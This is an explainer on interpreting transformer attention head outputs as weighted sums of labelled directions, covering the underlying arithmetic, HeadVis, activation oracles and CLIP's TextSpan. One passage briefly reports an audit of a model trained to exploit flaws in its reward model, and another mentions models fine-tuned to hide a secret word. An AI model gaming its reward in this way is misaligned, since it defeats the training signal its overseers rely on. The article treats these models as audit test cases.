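# Interpreting attention head outputs as combinations of labelled directions

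## What an attention head adds to the model's running representation

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind current chatbots and many image models. At each position of its input, a head gathers information from other positions and adds a vector, a long list of numbers, to the model's representation of that position. The individual numbers have no evident meaning, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have tried to write these vectors as weighted sums of a few directions, each with a label such as a word or a sentence. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the labels. The head computes the vector by plain arithmetic, however, and that arithmetic explains much of why the labels succeed or fail.

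### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and patches of the picture in an image model. Each token becomes a vector, and the sequence of vectors passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention module followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

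Neither part replaces the vectors it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. With $x^0$ for the starting vector, the stream after $L$ layers is

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}^{\,l} + \text{MLP}^{\,l}\right)$$

and each attention term is in turn a sum over heads. One head's share of the total, the head output, is thus a definite vector that an analyst can pull out and study alone.

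Much of the work on labelling these vectors concerns CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into a shared space, where an image and a fitting caption are close together. In the ViT-L/14 version, the image network is a transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads each. It adds a "class token" before the image patches and takes the image's final representation from the residual stream at that token's position.

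### One head, step by step

A head first computes attention weights. Two of its matrices turn the residual stream at position $i$ into a query and the stream at every position $j$ into a key. The better the query and key match, the larger the weight $A_{ij}$. The softmax function makes the weights for position $i$ non-negative and ensures they add up to 1. In GPT-style language models, the weights on later positions are zero, so information flows only forwards through the text.

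Elhage and colleagues describe the rest in three steps:

1. The value matrix $W_V$ turns the stream $x_j$ at each source position into a short value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. The output matrix $W_O$ turns this short vector into one as long as the residual stream, $h_i = W_O r_i$.

Put together, the head output is a sum over source positions:

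$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The value–output matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, is the same for every input. The head multiplies each source vector by this matrix and scales the result by the attention weight, so two positions that give the same weight to a source receive the same vector from it. Only the attention weights make the head nonlinear. If they are held fixed at the values recorded on a run of the model, the head output is a linear function of the vectors that enter the head.

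For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the head has one, with $W_V$ the row (1, 2) and $W_O$ the column (3, 1). Two source positions hold the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their values are 1 and 3. With attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the weighted sum is 2.5, and multiplying by $W_O$ gives (7.5, 2.5).

Software usually stacks the short vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the result is the same sum, so each head's output is well defined even in programs that never compute it separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several variants of attention used in newer models, including the grouped-query attention of Llama 3. In grouped-query attention, several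 heads share one value matrix, but each keeps its own output block, so the formula still holds for each head.

### A long vector in a small subspace

The last step produces the output (7.5, 2.5) by multiplying (3, 1) by a single number, 2.5. Whatever the sources contain, this head can only add a multiple of (3, 1), so all its outputs lie on one line in the plane.

Real heads have the same limit on a larger scale. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the value–output matrices of ViT-L/14 and gives their rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can produce, as 64. The head size is the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads, so with 16 heads the stream has 16 × 64 = 1,024 dimensions. A head's output is therefore a list of 1,024 numbers that always lies in one 64-dimensional subspace, whatever the picture or position. The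 value–output matrix has over a million entries, but it is the product of two matrices that have about 131,000 between them.

According to Elhage and colleagues, attention heads commonly have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Because each head adds to such a small part of the stream, two heads can use subspaces that don't overlap, so that neither changes what the other has added. The stream is too small for every head to do this. In ViT-L/14, 24 layers of 16 heads with 64 dimensions each give 24,576 output dimensions, but the stream has only 1,024, and the MLPs add to it too. Elhage and colleagues expect such crowded spaces to be unusually hard to interpret, which is one reason to study the contributions separately instead of their total.

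### Why no coordinate has a meaning of its own

If only 64 numbers go into a head output, it is tempting to skip the long vector and read the 64. A line of algebra rules this out. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replace $W_V$ with $M W_V$, and replace $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$. The short vector $r$ becomes $Mr$, with quite different numbers in it. The value–output matrix is

$$W_O M^{-1} M W_V = W_O W_V$$

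exactly as before, and the rest of the model runs unchanged. In the toy head $M$ is a single number: doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ turns the internal 2.5 into 5, and the output stays at (7.5, 2.5). With two internal dimensions the same trick can turn (1, 0) into (1, 1), so even the question of which coordinates are active has no fixed answer.

The long vector has a milder form of this problem. The whole residual stream could be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as long as every matrix that takes from it or adds to it were rotated to match. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, because nothing in the architecture ties a meaning to its axes. Barez and colleagues contrast it with the hidden layer of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A rotation would change what that function does, so single coordinates there (neurons)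 are at least candidates for interpretation, unlike single entries of a head output.

### Directions, projections and singular vectors

Rotating the axes doesn't change the lengths of vectors or the angles between them. A direction is a vector used only for where it points, usually scaled to length 1. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of a vector with a direction of length 1 measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

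The diagonal direction is (1, 1) scaled down to length 1, or about (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with the vector (4, 2) is about 4.24. Multiplying the direction by this number gives the projection, (3, 3), which is the point on the diagonal closest to (4, 2). Subtracting the projection from (4, 2) leaves the remainder, (1, −1), which is at right angles to the diagonal. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, here about 0.95. CLIP compares images with texts by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between their vectors.

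With several directions, we project the vector onto the space they span, and the amount of each direction in the projection (its coefficient) can differ from the vector's dot product with that direction. For example, (2, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its coefficient on (1, 0) is 1. But its dot product with (1, 0) is 2, because (1, 1) points partly in the same direction as (1, 0). For directions of length 1, dot products and coefficients agree when the directions are at right angles to one another. The directions of related words or sentences generally aren't, so a high dot product with one label's direction may come partly from the others, which makes it weaker evidence for that label.

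A single vector says little about a head, whose outputs change from input to input. To measure how well a set of directions $T$ fits them over a dataset, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, subtract the average output $c_{\text{avg}}$ from each of the $K$ outputs $c_k$, project the differences onto the span of $T$, and average the squared lengths:

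$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \text{Proj}_T\,(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\|^2$$

Dividing the variance along a direction by the total variance gives the share of variance explained. Suppose that a head produces (5, 1), (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 0) on four inputs. The average is (3, 1) and the total variance is 2.5. The horizontal direction accounts for 2.0 of that, or 80%. The vertical direction accounts for the other 20%, and the diagonal would account for 50%. The calculation subtracts the average, so a vector that the head adds to every input has no effect on the result, however large it is.

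These figures depend on the dataset, whereas singular vectors depend only on the matrix. Any matrix splits into pairs of input and output directions, and each pair has a strength called its singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For instance, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 5) and (0, 1) to (2, 0) has two pairs. One turns a horizontal input into a vertical output five times as long, and the other turns a vertical input into a horizontal output twice as long. The toy head's value–output matrix has only one pair with a nonzero singular value, which is about 7.1. The input direction of that pair is along (1, 2), and its output direction is along (3, 1).

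In ViT-L/14 each value–output matrix has 64 such pairs, which Gentile and colleagues describe as directions that the head reads from and writes to. They treat vectors as rows, so their "left" singular vectors are the input directions. The formulas above treat vectors as columns, which swaps the names. They caution that a large singular value does not guarantee a large contribution on any given picture, because how much of an output direction reaches the residual stream also depends on the attention weights and on how well the incoming vectors line up with the matching input direction.

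### More features than dimensions

In interpretability research, a feature is roughly a pattern in a model's internal vectors that tracks a concept and influences behaviour connected with it. If a model had no more features than dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and a dot product could measure each one without interference from the rest. The superposition hypothesis is that models store many more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

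Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, interfere with one another. A feature of strength 1 along one direction produces a reading of 1 on that direction and −0.5 on each of the other two. The largest reading identifies the feature when only one is active, but if all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions can hold a great many directions with only small overlaps, so the interference stays tolerable if few features are active at a time.

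The three directions also show that a vector can be written as a weighted sum in more than one way. Each direction equals minus the sum of the other two, so one unit of the first is the same vector as minus one unit of the second plus minus one unit of the third. When the candidate directions outnumber the dimensions, the weights are not unique, and an analyst needs another rule, such as a preference for fewer terms, to choose between descriptions that fit equally well.

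Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The main evidence for it is that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as they would if features had to share dimensions. But they cite work in which such neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons, and they note that methods built to find many directions can return interpretable ones even without superposition. It remains an open question whether 64 directions are enough to list what a single head adds, and a feature may also be spread over several heads.

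### Direct and indirect effects

A head's output affects the model's final output both directly and indirectly. It stays in the residual stream unless something later cancels it, and its direct effect comes from the model's last matrix acting on it there. Later heads and MLPs also receive it as part of their input, and the resulting changes in their outputs are its indirect effect.

The direct effect is the simpler of the two because it is linear if we ignore layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues apply CLIP's final projection matrix to every term of the residual sum, which turns each head's contribution into a vector of 768 numbers in the space shared by images and texts. In a language model, the unembedding matrix replaces the projection and gives each head's contribution to the score of every possible next token.

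To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation. They replaced direct contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured how often CLIP still matched a picture to the right class name. Ablating all the MLPs of ViT-L/14 at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating the attention layers before the last four made no significant difference, but including the last four reduced accuracy drastically. Because each head's output is a sum over source positions, the contributions from different positions can also be ablated separately. Averaging out the class token's contribution to itself, across all heads, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the useful direct effect comes from the image patches. The early layers still ran and fed the later ones throughout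 these tests, so the results don't show how much the last four layers depend on earlier ones.

Elhage and colleagues found in small language models that a head's effect can depend strongly on the later heads that use its output. That output can enter a later head through its queries, keys or values. Through queries and keys, it changes which positions the later head draws on. Through values, it changes what the later head moves, and the two then act like a single head whose value–output matrix is the product of theirs. In the best-known case, which works through the keys, an "induction head" finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. This requires a head in the previous layer to have copied information about each token to the position after it. Measuring only that earlier head's direct effect on the predictions would miss its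 main function.

Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads delete information. These heads attend mostly to the current position and add something like the negative of what is already there. A label on such an output would name what the head removes, so the sign of a coefficient matters as much as its size.

### What layer normalisation does to the sum

The model applies layer normalisation before each attention module and each MLP, and in many versions of CLIP again before the final projection. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned numbers. The subtraction and the learned numbers are the same for every input, so analysts fold them into the neighbouring matrices. Gentile and colleagues multiply the learned scales into the query, key and value matrices. They also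 remove from the weights the direction of the vector whose entries are all equal, because the subtraction eliminates it. That direction is a small exception to the rule that the residual stream has no special directions.

The division is harder to handle because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at that position. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation while the model processes each image, then treat them as constants. They absorb the scaling into the projection matrix and split the remaining shift equally among the terms for the separate heads and positions. The equal split is a bookkeeping convention. The contributions for that image then add up again.

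Removing a head can change how much every other contribution counts, because the stream is divided by its standard deviation to give the final representation. Suppose one head adds a vector large enough to double that standard deviation. Every other contribution then counts for half as much, although no other head's output has changed, and removing the head would double them again. Holding the divisor fixed therefore gives a correct breakdown of a result the model has already produced, but it can incorrectly predict the effect of an intervention. Elhage and colleagues also note that, because the divisor differs from layer to layer, the sizes of contributions that pass through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

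## Ways to summarise a head's output, and the case for labelled directions

A single head in ViT-L/14 adds 1,024 numbers at every position of every image. Any summary short enough to read must omit most of that information. Researchers have tried at least six kinds of summary, and each loses something different.

| Summary | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Which positions the head draws on, and how strongly | What the head adds |
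| Most active inputs | Real cases of the head at work | Weaker and rarer uses, and the rule behind the cases |
| Single name | One job, in a form that is easy to remember | Any other jobs, and all amounts |
| Plot or principal components | The main directions of variation and their sizes | What the directions mean |
| Free-text description | Concepts that no fixed list contains | Exact amounts, and the link from a phrase to part of the vector |
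| Labelled directions | Signed amounts that add up, and a remainder | Why the head attended where it did, and concepts without a label |

### Where the head attends

The attention pattern is the set of weights $A_{ij}$, so software can display it without further analysis. It doesn't show what the value–output matrix does with the source vectors. In the earlier toy head, the value matrix is the row (1, 2), so a source that holds (2, −1) has the value 2 − 2 = 0. The head could put all its attention on that source and add nothing to the residual stream.

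Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the long debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions. They trace much of the doubt to Jain and Wallace, who found in 2019 that very different attention weights could lead to identical predictions. An explanation based on attention can be plausible, in that it makes sense to people, without being faithful, which requires it to correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model.

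*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between attending and writing in four models that answer questions about images (InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, in two sizes each), with 1,152 heads per model. Each of the 6,000 prompts mixes five or six photographs with unrelated passages of text. A question then names an object that only one photograph contains, such as a zebra, and asks which of four captions fits that photograph. All four captions mention the object, so the model has to find the right photograph to answer.

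Park and colleagues scored every head in two ways, both at the last mention of the object:

- For the attention score, they added up the head's weights on each photograph and checked whether the right photograph had the largest total. The best head in each model succeeded on 87% to 92% of prompts, against 18% for guessing.
- For the output score, they trained a small linear probe on each head's weighted sum of values. The probe had to pick the right photograph out of 1,200 candidates. The best heads reached 47% to 60%, and the median head 8% to 10%.

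They recorded the weighted sum before the output matrix maps it to a longer vector. That matrix normally preserves all the information in the shorter vector, so recording the sum before this step matters little here.

The top 100 heads by attention score and the top 100 by output score had only 35 to 47 heads in common. Unrelated rankings would share about nine, so the two scores are somewhat related. But the head with the best attention score, which was the same in all four models, ranked between 33rd and 55th by output score. Heads with nearly equal attention scores could also differ about fourfold in output score.

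To see which heads the models use, Park and colleagues set the outputs of chosen heads to zero while the models answered yes-or-no questions about sets of photographs. Removing heads with high scores on both measures lowered accuracy most consistently. In a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, removing 30 of these heads lowered accuracy on two-photograph prompts by 21 percentage points more than removing 30 random heads did. The difference was 13 points for heads with only a high attention score and 2 points for heads with only a high output score. The pattern varies between models. In InternVL3.5-8B, removing heads with only a high attention score sometimes lowered accuracy as much as removing heads with high scores on both measures.

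The 2-point result is a problem for descriptions of outputs too, because a head's output can contain information that a probe recovers but the model hardly uses.

### Examples, names and plots

Another common way to study a head is to run it over a large body of text and look at the cases where it is most active. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for doing this. The tool shows the strongest examples with their attention patterns, lists the tokens that the head most often attends from and to, and plots the head's activity. The website Neuronpedia now hosts it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

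Luger and colleagues tried it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described one of these as a "line width" head because it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The examples showed that the head also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the second part of a year to the first (the tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776). But the examples didn't show the whole rule. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

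This head is clearly polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates, from a qualitative study of every head in GPT-2 Small, that at least 90% are polysemantic. If that is right, a single name fits very few heads.

A name can also be too narrow. Anthropic's researchers had called another head in Haiku 3.5 the "answer selection" head because of its role in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its one general function is to copy content the model has marked as relevant. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

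Automatic naming doesn't remove the difficulty. The descriptions on Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page come from an explainer that OpenAI wrote. A typical one, 'attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android"', leaves out what the head adds. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) covers a method that starts from a neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that activate it, and describes the heads responsible. This describes only what those heads do for one neuron, which may be a small part of what they do overall.

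The tokens in an example are sometimes misleading. One head in Haiku 3.5 attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh. The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

They eventually worked out that the head picks out places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list four cities in a country and one foreign city, and then name the country. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But many of the head's real examples fit this rule poorly, so the rule probably describes only part of what the head does.

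Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis applies it to a head's queries, keys and outputs at the pairs of positions where the head adds the most. Each point in the output plot is one source's term in the head's sum, $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. The line width head's three jobs form separate clusters, while the answer selection head produces one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues use these plots only to suggest hypotheses. Clusters can separate along directions that don't affect the head's attention, or in dimensions that the plot omits.

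PCA also gives an upper bound for labelled directions, because no set of $k$ directions explains more variance than the first $k$ principal components. In the earlier example of a head with four outputs, the first component is the horizontal direction, which explains 80% of the variance. If the diagonal were the only labelled direction, the variance explained would fall to 50%. Principal components don't come with labels, however, and because they are perpendicular to one another, they can mix concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular.

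### Descriptions in free text

Researchers have also trained language models to describe internal vectors in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of a model, the oracle, to answer questions about vectors taken from the original. They add the vector to the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token, after the second layer, and put the question in the text that follows. They train the oracle on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about hidden instructions, classifies texts, or predicts the words before or after the vector's position.

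One of their tests used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It is hard to tell what this score measures because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle could rebuild the surrounding text from the vector and answer from that text alone.

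In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns a vector into a text of under 500 tokens, and a second model rebuilds the vector from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the rebuilt vectors explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

Many of the details in these texts are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The broad themes were more reliable, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. An analyst also can't tell which part of the vector led to which phrase. In a closely related project, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev found that simple linear probes always beat the text on classification tasks, because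 converting the vector into words loses so much information.

No published work seems to apply either method to the output of a single head. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles for residual-stream vectors, differences between such vectors, and directions from sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream at one layer. A head's output is one of hundreds of terms in that stream and lies in a small subspace, so it would be unlike most of the training data. Both methods also rescale every vector to a standard length, which removes the difference between weak and strong outputs.

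It may be possible to overcome these obstacles. Lin and Chanin describe work by Francesco Zaffino, who used a natural language autoencoder to explain directions from sparse autoencoders. Quirks of the model tended to affect the explanations less after he made the directions look more like ordinary residual-stream vectors. The same approach might work for head outputs.

### What a labelled basis keeps

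A labelled basis approximates the head output $h$ by a weighted sum of directions $t_k$ that each have a name:

$$h = \bar{h} + \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, t_k + e$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the head's average output, the $\alpha_k$ are the coefficients and $e$ is the remainder. An invented example is 0.8 of "a snowy landscape" minus 0.3 of "a crowded street", plus a remainder. This description keeps the sign and amount of each direction, and the descriptions of two heads can be added if both use the same directions. Gandelsman and colleagues' method for CLIP, TextSpan, chooses directions that come from sentences. For language models, the directions can come from tokens instead. Sparse autoencoders learn the directions, which are then labelled.

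The equation doesn't show why the head wrote what it did. For example, one head in Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. HeadVis can split this head's output into labelled features, and the top one is roughly "say a line break". That label is correct, but it misses the rhyme because the information about it is entirely in the queries and keys, so a labelled basis complements the attention pattern but can't replace it.

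The argument for a labelled basis has several steps, each open to objection. Heads act by adding vectors, directions in the space of those vectors represent concepts, and those directions have names that were not derived from the head. If a few of the directions reproduce most of what a head adds, and an analyst can measure the remainder, then their names and the amount of each give a short description that other people can check.

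### Head outputs add up

Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can describe each head's term separately, but later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP outputs zero until its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each add 1 to that input. Either head alone has no effect, but together they produce an activation of 0.5, and no coefficient determines how to divide it between them. Kadem and Zheng mention the effects of layer normalisation and the ability of later components to compensate for a removed head.

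Defenders of labelled directions can reply with a narrower claim, that the coefficients describe only what the head wrote. That description stays true whatever later layers do with the output. If the divisor in layer normalisation is held fixed, the labelled parts also still add up when a later head or MLP multiplies the stream by its first matrix, because the nonlinearity comes after that step.

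Labelled directions work well for late heads whose effect is mostly direct, but for early heads the labels describe only the first step of a longer process.

### Directions carry meaning

Steering experiments provide some of the evidence for this premise. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text description of its residual stream at the end of the first line, replaced the rabbit theme with a mouse theme, and turned both versions back into vectors. They then rescaled the difference to a chosen length and added it to the residual stream at that position only. In about half the attempts, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. The direction was evidently related to the planned rhyme, although some completions were garbled.

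Some features need more than one dimension. If a model stores the hour as a point on a clock face, it needs two directions. Neither is enough alone, since 10 o'clock and 2 o'clock are at the same height. Copying is a harder case, because a head that copies has a different output for each thing it can copy. Luger and colleagues say that existing methods that give each feature a single output direction split copying into many features. They hope that most of what attention layers do needs only two to six dimensions at a time, but they suspect that the answer selection head needs many more.

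The arithmetic doesn't require one concept per direction, so several labels can cover a larger space together. Labels for a few different hours would span the clock face, and an analyst could read their coefficients jointly. This reply is less convincing for copying, because a long list of labels such as "say Paris" and "say seven" may reproduce every output but leave out the rule that the head repeats relevant content.

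The meaning of a direction also depends on the component that receives it. Luger and colleagues found features for several kinds of relevant content, including "correct answer", that are almost at right angles in the residual stream. The key matrix of the answer selection head maps them close together, so this head responds to them in nearly the same way.

### The names come from outside the head

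CLIP's sentence vectors and the token directions in an unembedding matrix exist before anyone looks at a particular head. They are therefore less flexible than a name a researcher invents after browsing the head's strongest examples, and are better evidence when they fit.

But the vocabulary may lack the concept needed to describe a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection to both token readouts and sparse autoencoders, which can only describe a vector as a sum of items from a fixed list. They had automated agents audit a model that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model that scores answers during training. One symptom was that the model added chocolate to recipes. Using the sparse autoencoder, the agents found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a flawed scorer. The free-text descriptions often expressed that idea.

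Something similar may happen with heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the ten best-matching tokens for each of the five most important heads on a given picture. Some lists clearly match the model's answer, while others are only weakly related to it or mostly reflect the background. Perhaps no token names what those heads write, or perhaps the concept is there but a direct comparison with tokens misses it. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) somewhat supports the second explanation, because it obtains readable words for image content by first passing the vectors through a transformation built from heads that read text in pictures.

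One reply is that the vocabulary can grow. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes language models to describe a learned direction without seeing example texts, so the labels needn't come from a fixed list. Another reply is that a missing concept will end up in the remainder, where the analyst can notice it.

The remainder reveals only some of the gaps in a vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary has "horse" and "stripes" but no "zebra", and the zebra direction is close to a combination of the other two. The fit then returns "horse" plus "stripes" with a small remainder, so a head that responds to zebras appears to respond to two separate things.

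### A few directions are enough

The value–output matrix limits a head in ViT-L/14 to 64 dimensions, but a description with 64 labels would be tedious to read. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* gives some hope that fewer would be enough. It used sparse autoencoders to find sparse, interpretable decompositions of attention-layer outputs in several model families, with up to 2 billion parameters. "Sparse" here means that only a few directions from a large dictionary are active on any one input. A labelled basis has to be small in total, which is a stronger requirement, because a head could use few directions on each input and still use hundreds over a whole dataset.

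Polysemantic heads illustrate this worry, since each additional job may need its own directions. But they are also a reason to use several directions instead of one name. Luger and colleagues point out that an MLP neuron can only write along one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head has many output dimensions and can put unrelated information in different ones. If a head has three jobs, a basis with a few labelled directions for each job might describe it well.

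A few directions probably can't summarise a head that copies arbitrary content. The number of directions is therefore best chosen separately for each head, by plotting variance explained against the number of labels.

### The remainder is measurable

An analyst can calculate how much of the variance in a head's output the labels leave unexplained. Attention patterns, top examples and single names provide no comparable measure.

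Many bases can fit equally well, and the problem gets worse with more labels. If an analyst projects the label directions into a head's 64-dimensional output space, any 64 of them that are linearly independent there will fit the head's output exactly, even if they belong to sentences drawn at random.

Natural language autoencoders show the same difficulty in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements did more harm on average, but the results were too noisy to check any one statement. Chalnev points out more generally that training for reconstruction favours text that helps rebuild the vector, whether or not that text is a faithful explanation.

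The usual way to guard against a lucky fit is to set a stricter test. If ten labelled directions explain nearly as much of the variance in a head's output as ten principal components, and far more than the best ten from an equally large pool of random directions, the fit is unlikely to be luck. The pools have to be the same size because a search through thousands of candidates will find some good matches by chance.

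Even a strict comparison of this kind can't distinguish "zebra" from "horse plus stripes" if both fit. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the fit, such as how the head responds to a horse without stripes, or how the model changes when one labelled part is removed. The remainder's share of the variance is also an unreliable guide to its influence, since a remainder with 5% of the variance may contain the one signal that a later layer uses.

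## Labelling head outputs with sentences in image–text models

CLIP suits labelled directions better than most models because its text encoder turns any sentence into a vector in the same space as the image representation. An analyst can get a "snow" direction by encoding the word. Gandelsman and colleagues used this shared space to label 64 heads of ViT-L/14 with TextSpan. Other researchers have since reanalysed TextSpan and extended it to other models.

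### One space for images and sentences

CLIP learns from batches of captioned images. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch. The trained model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes (zero-shot classification). The analyst puts each class name into a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image.

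A sentence $t$ thus has a vector $M_{\text{text}}(t)$, which defines a direction. CLIP's final projection matrix $P$ maps a head output $h$ into the same space, giving the contribution $c = Ph$, and the dot product

$$\langle M_{\text{text}}(t),\, c \rangle$$

measures how far that contribution extends towards the sentence. The image representation is a sum, so these dot products add up as well. If a picture's representation has a dot product of 12 with "a snowy landscape" and one head's contribution has a dot product of 3, that head supplies a quarter of the match.

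However, training compares captions only with the sum. It doesn't directly push any single head to write along directions that sentences can describe, and one head could cancel much of what another adds. Experiments are needed to determine whether individual heads line up with sentences.

### How TextSpan chooses sentences

TextSpan looks for a set of $m$ sentences that explains as much as possible of the variance in one head's outputs. Trying every set is out of the question, since there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 10 sentences from a pool of 3,498. The algorithm is therefore greedy and chooses one sentence at a time:

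1. Run the model on $K$ images and record the head's contribution to each image representation. These contributions are the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Encode the candidate sentences as the rows of a matrix $R$, and keep only the part of each row that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
3. Compute the dot product of every candidate with every output, $D = RC^T$. A candidate's score is the variance of its row in $D$.
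4. Choose the candidate $r$ with the highest score and add its sentence to the list.
5. Remove the chosen direction from every output: $c_k \leftarrow c_k - \dfrac{\langle c_k, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}\, r$. Add the removed part to a running reconstruction of that output.
6. Remove the chosen direction from every remaining candidate in the same way.
7. Go back to step 3 until the list has $m$ sentences.

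Step 2 strongly affects what a label means because it can discard most of the sentence's vector. A sentence vector has 768 dimensions and the head's outputs occupy 64 of them, so a vector pointing in a random direction would keep about a twelfth of its squared length. The words may describe the discarded part rather than the direction that receives the label.

The score partly prevents this. It equals the variance along the candidate's direction multiplied by the squared length of what remains of the candidate, so a sentence that lies mostly outside the head's space gets a lower score for the same variance. As a result, the highest-scoring sentence isn't always the one that would explain the most variance.

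*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) proves that TextSpan is a lightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm published in 2006. The older algorithm omits step 2 and scores candidates by the sum of absolute dot products instead of the variance. It also leaves the candidates unchanged and refits all the chosen ones together after each choice. If both algorithms use the same pool and score, they choose the same sentences and leave the same remainder.

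Their proof also clarifies step 6. After step 5, the outputs have no component along the chosen direction, so removing that direction from the candidates cannot change the candidates' dot products with the outputs or any later score. Step 6 only changes which direction the algorithm removes from the outputs next.

### A worked example: "red" and "red square"

For example, a head might have two output dimensions. The first coordinate tracks how red the picture is and the second how square the object is, both relative to the average. The pool has two candidates, "red" with the vector (1, 0) and "red square" with the vector (0.8, 0.6), and both vectors have length 1.

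| Output | Dot product with "red" | Dot product with "red square" | Output after removing "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | (0, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −2.2 | (0, −1) |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | (0, −1) |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average output is zero, and the total variance is 5. "Red" scores 4 and "red square" scores 2.92, so the algorithm chooses "red", which explains 4 of the 5 units of variance, or 80%.

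The algorithm then removes the red direction from the other candidate, "red square". The dot product of "red square" with "red" is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.6), a pure "square" direction. The algorithm chooses this direction in the next round because it is the only candidate with any length left. It accounts for the remaining 20% of the variance but still carries the label "red square".

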